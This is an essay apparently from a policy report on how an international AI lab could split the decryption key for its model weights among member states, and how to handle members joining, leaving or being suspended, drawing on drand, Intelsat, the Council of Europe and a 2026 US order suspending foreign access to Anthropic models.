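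A model can also remain dangerous after better models exist. One that can help somebody design a biological weapon stays dangerous until the world has a defence against that weapon. The danger from a model that finds flaws in software fades sooner, as companies repair the flaws, although old software often stays in use for years. Forethought's draft treaty would require that the lab's models cannot help rogue actors develop or use novel bioweapons, and that nobody can realistically alter the models to make them unsafe. The second requirement is hard to guarantee once the weights have escaped, because a state that has them can train them further in private.

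The lab should therefore choose which old ciphertexts to track down more by what each model can do, and whether open models can already do the same, than by its age. It should spend more effort on an outdated model with a dangerous ability that no open model has than on a newer one that is only good at office work.

### Copies in readable form

Replacing the key does not protect weights that somebody has already copied in readable form. Anyone with such a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without a share, file key or ciphertext. A host state could have made a copy while its data centre was running the model, as could the machine that re-encrypted the weights after an earlier departure. Under Forethought's plan, the lab would contract one or more companies to develop its models, and their computers would hold the weights before they were first encrypted.

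The draft treaty makes the lab the owner of the models it develops. Ownership might give the lab a legal claim against a former member that ran a copy, but it would not give the lab a technical way to get the copy back.

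## Procedures for joining, leaving and suspension

Nine states could reshare a key to a new list of members in seconds. Most of the work is in agreeing on the list, choosing a threshold and checking who will receive shares beforehand, and in destroying the old shares afterwards. Forethought's draft treaty does not specify any of these steps, so the three procedures in this section are our own, based on the protocols described earlier and the practice of other organisations.

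The closest working example is the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that produces public random numbers. Each member runs a program called drand on a server and holds a share of a signature key. At fixed intervals, a minimum number of servers (the threshold) jointly sign a message, and a fingerprint of the signature serves as the random number. Anyone can check it against a single public key, which is built into some applications. drand's *Deployment guide* explains that members can join or leave, and the threshold can change, without changing this key. In early 2021, the League voted on new members every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins League of Entropy* (2021). drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) reports that the League was running 23 servers by October 2023.

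### The threshold after a change of number

The table applies the two-thirds rule to lists of different lengths (own arithmetic).

| States on the list | Threshold | Refusals that block decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |

When a tenth state joins, the threshold has to rise from six to seven to keep Forethought's condition that two-thirds of the founders agree. If it stayed at six, five founders and the newcomer could open the weights, whereas any group of seven includes at least six founders. Raising the threshold also makes a rival list harder to create, because any two groups large enough to open the weights would share at least four states, instead of two (own arithmetic). However, it makes the lab easier to paralyse, since four states could block a decision instead of five.

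The two-thirds rule no longer guarantees the participation of six founders once a third newcomer joins. The threshold for twelve states is eight, which three newcomers and only five founders could meet. To keep the guarantee, the lab would have to raise the threshold by one for every newcomer, to nine for twelve states (own arithmetic).

Intelsat's founders faced a similar problem with votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the interim agreements of 1964 capped the newcomers' combined votes at 17% and reduced every founder's votes in proportion, so the United States could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, but for some of them the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. A lab could write a similar deadline into its voting rules, but lowering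 a key's threshold would still require enough states to carry out a handover.

The League of Entropy sets its thresholds much lower. drand's *Concepts* requires a threshold of more than half the servers. When the League wound down one of its networks, it voted to go from 21 servers with a threshold of 11 to 14 servers with a threshold of 8, according to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. A low threshold makes sense for a random-number service because the service is useless to its users if it stops. A lab can wait a week to open a model, and a leak would be much worse for it than a delay.

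### Joining

The procedure begins once the new state's accession is legally in force and the members have voted to give it a share. At least six of the nine existing members act as senders, and all ten states receive new shares with a threshold of seven.

1. The newcomer creates an identity key, the long-term key with which it will sign its messages. Its representatives hand the public half to each of the nine states in person.
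2. The newcomer obtains the lab's public key and the current list of commitments from several members separately and compares the copies.
3. The states sign an entry in the shared record with the ten members, their identity keys, the new threshold and the time at which the new shares take over.
4. At least six old states hand over the key. The recipients check that each sender has published exactly seven commitments.
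5. Two groups of seven states, which between them include all ten, each decrypt a harmless test message.
6. The old states delete their old shares. The change is complete when at least four of them have given convincing evidence of deletion.

The first step matters because the senders encrypt the newcomer's numbers with the public key they are given, and whoever holds the matching private key can read them. An intruder who substituted its own key would receive a genuine share, and every later check would succeed. Once the newcomer has a verified identity key, it can use that key to sign the temporary encryption keys for each handover.

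drand takes a shortcut when it sets up a network. One server, the coordinator, collects everybody's public keys and sends out the list. drand's *Security Model* calls this "trust on first use" and treats the coordinator as fully honest for this step. That may be reasonable for volunteers who produce random numbers. A lab has much more to lose from a false key, and its members already have embassies in one another's capitals, so they can afford to check in person.

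Other parts of drand's procedure would suit a lab well. drand's *Command-line tools* describes a proposal file that sorts the servers into joiners, remainers and leavers. The operators can inspect this file before the resharing starts, and existing members can accept or reject the proposal. By default, drand abandons the resharing if it isn't complete within 24 hours. A rejection does not automatically stop the process, so a lab would need a rule on how many rejections would stop it.

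A resharing in drand needs enough online, honest servers to meet both the old threshold and the new one. For the tenth state's admission, this means six members of the old group and seven of the new one. The receiving servers also check that each sender has split its real share. Afterwards, the operators check which servers finished successfully and decide whether to run the resharing again. The servers also publish the public key they ended up with, so anyone can see whether the group has split. This check is important because drand does not fully guarantee that all servers receive the same messages.

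The newest protocols are also designed for such changes. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) describe one that allows high thresholds and separates the states that contribute old shares from those that receive new ones. SSV Network's *Change Operator Set*, a manual for people who split a blockchain key among several operators, lists the steps in a sensible order. The owner signs an authorisation before the resharing, reviews the output, removes the old shares from the network and then registers the new operators.

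If several states want to join within a year or two, the lab should admit them on the same day, as the League did with its quarterly rounds, because after every handover the members have to close another epoch by deleting their old shares.

### Leaving with notice

When a state leaves on friendly terms, the lab has time and a cooperative partner, and it should use both before the exit date. The precedents differ a good deal in how much notice they require. Under Article XVI of Intelsat's definitive agreement, a country could normally leave three months after giving notice. Article 7 of the statute of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, usually requires longer. A member that gives notice in the first nine months of a financial year leaves at the end of that year, and one that gives notice later leaves at the end of the next.

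Either period is long enough for the technical work. The formal notice triggers the resharing. Any six of the nine states, which can include the departing state if it is willing, then reshare the key to the eight remaining states. The threshold stays at six.

1. When the notice arrives, the lab stops sending the leaver copies of new models and new wrapped keys.
2. The members agree on a date for the handover, well before the legal exit date, and carry it out.
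3. The eight remaining states jointly generate a new key and use it for all new models.
4. The lab re-encrypts the old models it wants to protect, beginning with the most dangerous.
5. The leaver gives the lab an inventory of every disk that has held the weights, encrypted or readable. Inspectors check it and watch the disks being destroyed.
6. Two groups of six states, together including all eight, decrypt test messages under both keys. The inspectors then sign the inventory.

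The handover in the second step is useful even though the lab is about to replace the key. Re-encrypting old models requires six shares of the old key, and tracking down copies may take months. If the remaining states relied on their old shares during that time, they could not safely delete them, and the leaver's share would remain useful to any five states that wanted to open the weights. After the handover, four of the eight can close the old epoch immediately by deleting their old shares.

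In drand, a departing server contributes numbers made from its old share but receives none, and it can disconnect before the others have finished. A joint lab would be wise to also require the departing state's key office to erase its share in front of witnesses, and the treaty could let the lab hold back the state's equity payments until the inspectors have signed off. Neither measure rules out a hidden copy, but a state that leaves on good terms has an incentive to cooperate while it is still owed money.

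Brexit shows that the other members may start moving sensitive work away from a departing member before its membership ends. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has an encrypted service for governments that is harder to jam or imitate than the open signal. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it was leaving the Union. In January 2018, while Britain was still a member, the other states decided to move the back-up centre for Galileo's security monitoring from Britain to Spain. Britain left on 31 January 2020 and lost access to the encrypted service when the transition period ended at the end of that year, though British phones can still use the open signal.

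The parallel with a joint lab is limited because old navigation signals are worth very little. Once a satellite operator changes the keys, a former user's old keys unlock nothing of value. An old AI model may still be valuable or dangerous years later, so the lab has to do the slow work in the fourth and fifth steps, which the satellite operator can largely skip.

If a second state gives notice during the first one's notice period, the members can remove both in a single handover to a five-of-seven threshold. If four leave, the remaining five cannot carry out a handover without a leaver's help. The treaty should therefore oblige every departing state to take part in a handover if the others ask, and this obligation should last until the handover has succeeded.

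### Three ways to suspend a member

Suspension, unlike departure, is meant to be reversible. A vote triggers it, and the suspended state will probably not cooperate. The lab can respond in three ways.

A software block makes the lab's machines reject partial results from the suspended state, but the state's share remains valid. The threshold stays at six, but only eight states can now contribute, so any three of them can block a decryption by refusing. The machines' operators can impose or lift the block within minutes. To check that it works, they send a test request that includes the suspended state's partial result and confirm that the machine rejects it.

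The block is weak because it exists only in the lab's software. The suspended state and any five others can combine their results on another machine. The lab also has to include the suspended state in every refresh or stop refreshing. If it refreshes without the state, the state's share becomes useless and the suspension is no longer a simple block.

The other eight states can hand over the key without the suspended state. Six of them pass it to a list of eight, again with a threshold of six. As with a departure, two groups that together cover the list then run test decryptions, followed by at least four deletions. If the suspension ends, the state rejoins as a newcomer, with a new check of its identity key and a second handover.

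In addition to the handover, the eight states generate a new key and re-encrypt the models under it. The suspended state and five partners can then open only old ciphertext, even if every state has kept its old share. This is the strongest protection, but it exposes the weights in readable form during re-encryption, and the lab still has to find old copies.

| | Software block | Handover | Handover and new key |
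|---|---|---|---|
| Can the suspended state and five others open current models? | Yes | Yes, if they all kept old shares | No, unless they kept the file keys or old copies |
| Who must act to reverse it? | The operators of the machines | Six of the eight states | Six of the eight states, for both keys |
| Technical cost of reversing it | Almost none | One handover | Two handovers and new copies of the models for the state's data centre |

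Even the slowest reversal takes only hours technically, but a handover is much harder to reverse politically than a software block, because six of the eight states have to carry out a second handover to restore the suspended member's share. If a tribunal finds that the suspension was wrongful, three states can still keep the member out by withholding their shares (own arithmetic). Under a software block, the suspended member keeps its share, so reinstating it doesn't require a handover.

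One possible compromise is to prepare the state's return during the handover. The six senders would make nine new shares, including one for the suspended state. They would split each number for that share into two parts and send one part to the suspended state and the other to a tribunal. Neither could use the share alone. If the tribunal overturned the suspension, it would release its parts, and the state would have a working share without anyone else's consent. The threshold would be six of nine throughout. The drawback is that the other states would have to renew the dormant share in every refresh, and a tribunal that sided with the suspended state could activate it early. (This is our own suggestion and has no security proof.)

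### A fast exclusion and a slow one

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can cut off foreign users when it needs nobody else's consent. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Anthropic had given European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to its Mythos 5 model on 2 June. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to the press.

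The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A suspected way around Fable's safeguards had prompted the order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found the method. Anthropic replied that it had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey judge that the reason given for the order proved overstated.

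The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give as the date the order ended. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that the company had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity.

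The cut-off resembles a software block. The company switched a service off and back on in less than three weeks, without having to move keys or recover copies. Customers had never held the weights, so they had nothing to keep or give back. They also had no way to object, which a key share is supposed to change.

Russia's exclusion from the Council of Europe was permanent. Under Article 8 of the Council's statute, the Committee of Ministers can suspend a member's right of representation for a serious violation, ask it to withdraw, and end its membership if it refuses. The Committee suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March. Under the usual notice rule it would have remained a member until the end of the year, but the Committee ended its membership on 16 March.

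Russia was suspended from the Council of Europe for nineteen days before its final exclusion. During that time it had no seat but was still a member with obligations. A lab could use the same two stages, imposing a software block on the day of the vote and carrying out the handover only after a hearing. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had imposed a milder sanction in 2014, when it took away the Russian delegation's voting rights after the annexation of Crimea. It accepted the delegation back with full rights in 2019. A lab should expect some suspensions to last for years and still be reversed.

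### The suspended state's case for safeguards

A suspended state has a good argument that the rules should protect it. Forethought proposes dividing the key to stop the most powerful member from taking control, but this offers little protection if members can remove inconvenient states one by one.

Under the two-thirds rule, four handovers could leave only two of the nine states holding the key, even though each handover had the required majority of the current list (own arithmetic). Six states could first pass the key to themselves, with a threshold of four. Four of those six could then drop the other two and set a threshold of three. Three of the remaining four could drop the fourth and set a threshold of two, which would let two of them remove the third. The states dropped later would have to be short-sighted enough to help with the earlier removals, a kind of mistake governments have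 made before.

A simple safeguard is to keep the threshold at six during any suspension, however many members are suspended. The list of active states could then never shrink below six. However, this increases the risk of paralysis. With seven active states, two refusals would block a decryption, and with six, one would (own arithmetic).

The suspended state would also ask for reasons and a hearing. Intelsat's agreement offered both to some extent. Its Assembly could treat a country as having withdrawn only after considering the country's response and finding that it had broken its obligations. Its Board could suspend a participating telecommunications body for most other breaches only if the body had not corrected them within three months of a written warning. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued for a statutory process that is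 transparent, fair and based on technical facts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who decides on access to frontier models, by what published criteria, and what recourse the excluded have. The same questions apply to a lab that can suspend its members.

A wrongful suspension can also do harm that no later handover can repair. While one founder is excluded, the others might release a model's weights or deploy a system that the founder would have helped to block. Released weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. The lab should therefore postpone irreversible decisions until the tribunal has ruled, unless all the remaining members agree that an emergency makes this impossible. A time limit would also help, so that a suspension lapses if the members do not confirm it within, say, 60 days.

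The main argument against such safeguards is that they warn a state that may be dangerous. Three months to put things right would be far too long for a government that is copying weights. The treaty could allow an immediate but temporary block, with the hearing afterwards.

### Between the vote and the handover

After a state learns that its partners may suspend it, its share can still help to open the weights until they close the old epoch. A secret vote would shorten this period, but it is hard to combine with a hearing, and nine governments are unlikely to keep it secret.

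The share itself is less dangerous than it seems, because the warned state needs five partners to use it, and six states could already have opened the weights before the vote. The vote mainly gives them a reason to do so now. Any four of the other eight states can prevent this by refusing decryption requests until the handover is complete (own arithmetic). Their refusal doesn't affect models that are already running, because the data centres have the file keys. If those four states then delete their old shares, they close the epoch permanently.

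The greater risk is that a state hosting a data centre will use the warning to save the ciphertext, extract file keys from running machines or copy the weights in readable form, all of which it can do without a partner. The lab should therefore cut the data centre's connections to the lab's other sites and stop sending it new models before doing anything with the key. It could also use Forethought's kill switches to stop the machines.

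A state facing suspension has access to the same switches, so it could retaliate for losing its share by shutting down everyone's data centres. The lab has to revoke that access at the same moment as it imposes the software block.

A sensible order for the first day would be:

1. The lab blocks the state's partial results, revokes its access to the kill switches and isolates its data centre.
2. At least four other states stop answering decryption requests.
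3. The members inform the suspended state of the reasons and set a date for the hearing.
4. If the temporary block is confirmed, six states carry out the handover, and at least four delete their old shares.
5. If the state hosted copies of the models, the lab replaces the key.

If the hearing clears the state, the lab only has to lift the block, because no share has changed. Carrying out the handover before the hearing would give the six senders a veto over the state's return, unless they had prepared a dormant share. The members might still be tempted to do the handover first because the cryptography is so fast.

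### When the main host leaves

The United States would be the hardest member to remove under Forethought's plan. It would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block any suspension, including its own unless the treaty barred states from voting on their own cases.

The United States would have no cryptographic veto, because six of the other eight founders could hand the key to a list of states that excludes it. Those eight could ignore a legal result they disagreed with, but the handover would not give them control of any American data centre. The United States would still have the ciphertext of every model stored there and could extract the file keys of the models that were running. It would be unable to decrypt only the models that its data centres had never opened, because for those it would need five other states' old shares from the same epoch.

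If the lab's contractors were American companies, a letter like the one in June could shut the lab's foreign staff out of half its data centres overnight, even while the United States remained a member and kept its key share. The other founders could still refuse future decryptions, but they could not make the contractors let their staff back in.

The remaining members would also have trouble replacing the hardware. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI computing power at about a tenth of that of the United States, and expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. The eight might be able to pool what they have by training a model across several countries, but nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques for this work for the largest models. Distributed training would not necessarily keep the weights from the main host either, because in many such arrangements each site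 holds a complete copy.

The eight states would have more leverage through trade than through the key. Forethought suggests that the four chip-supply states could threaten to withhold equipment to bring the United States into the project. They could make the same threat to keep it there, or to get inspectors into its data centres after it left. Withholding equipment would also hurt their own companies, so the threat may not be very credible in a small dispute.

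The lab can prepare for a US departure while relations are good. It should keep an up-to-date encrypted copy of every important model at two or more sites outside the United States, with the wrapped keys stored separately from the files. Once a year, six of the other eight founders should open one model without American help and run it on their own hardware. This would show whether they can run the lab without its main host, which requires working hardware as well as key shares.
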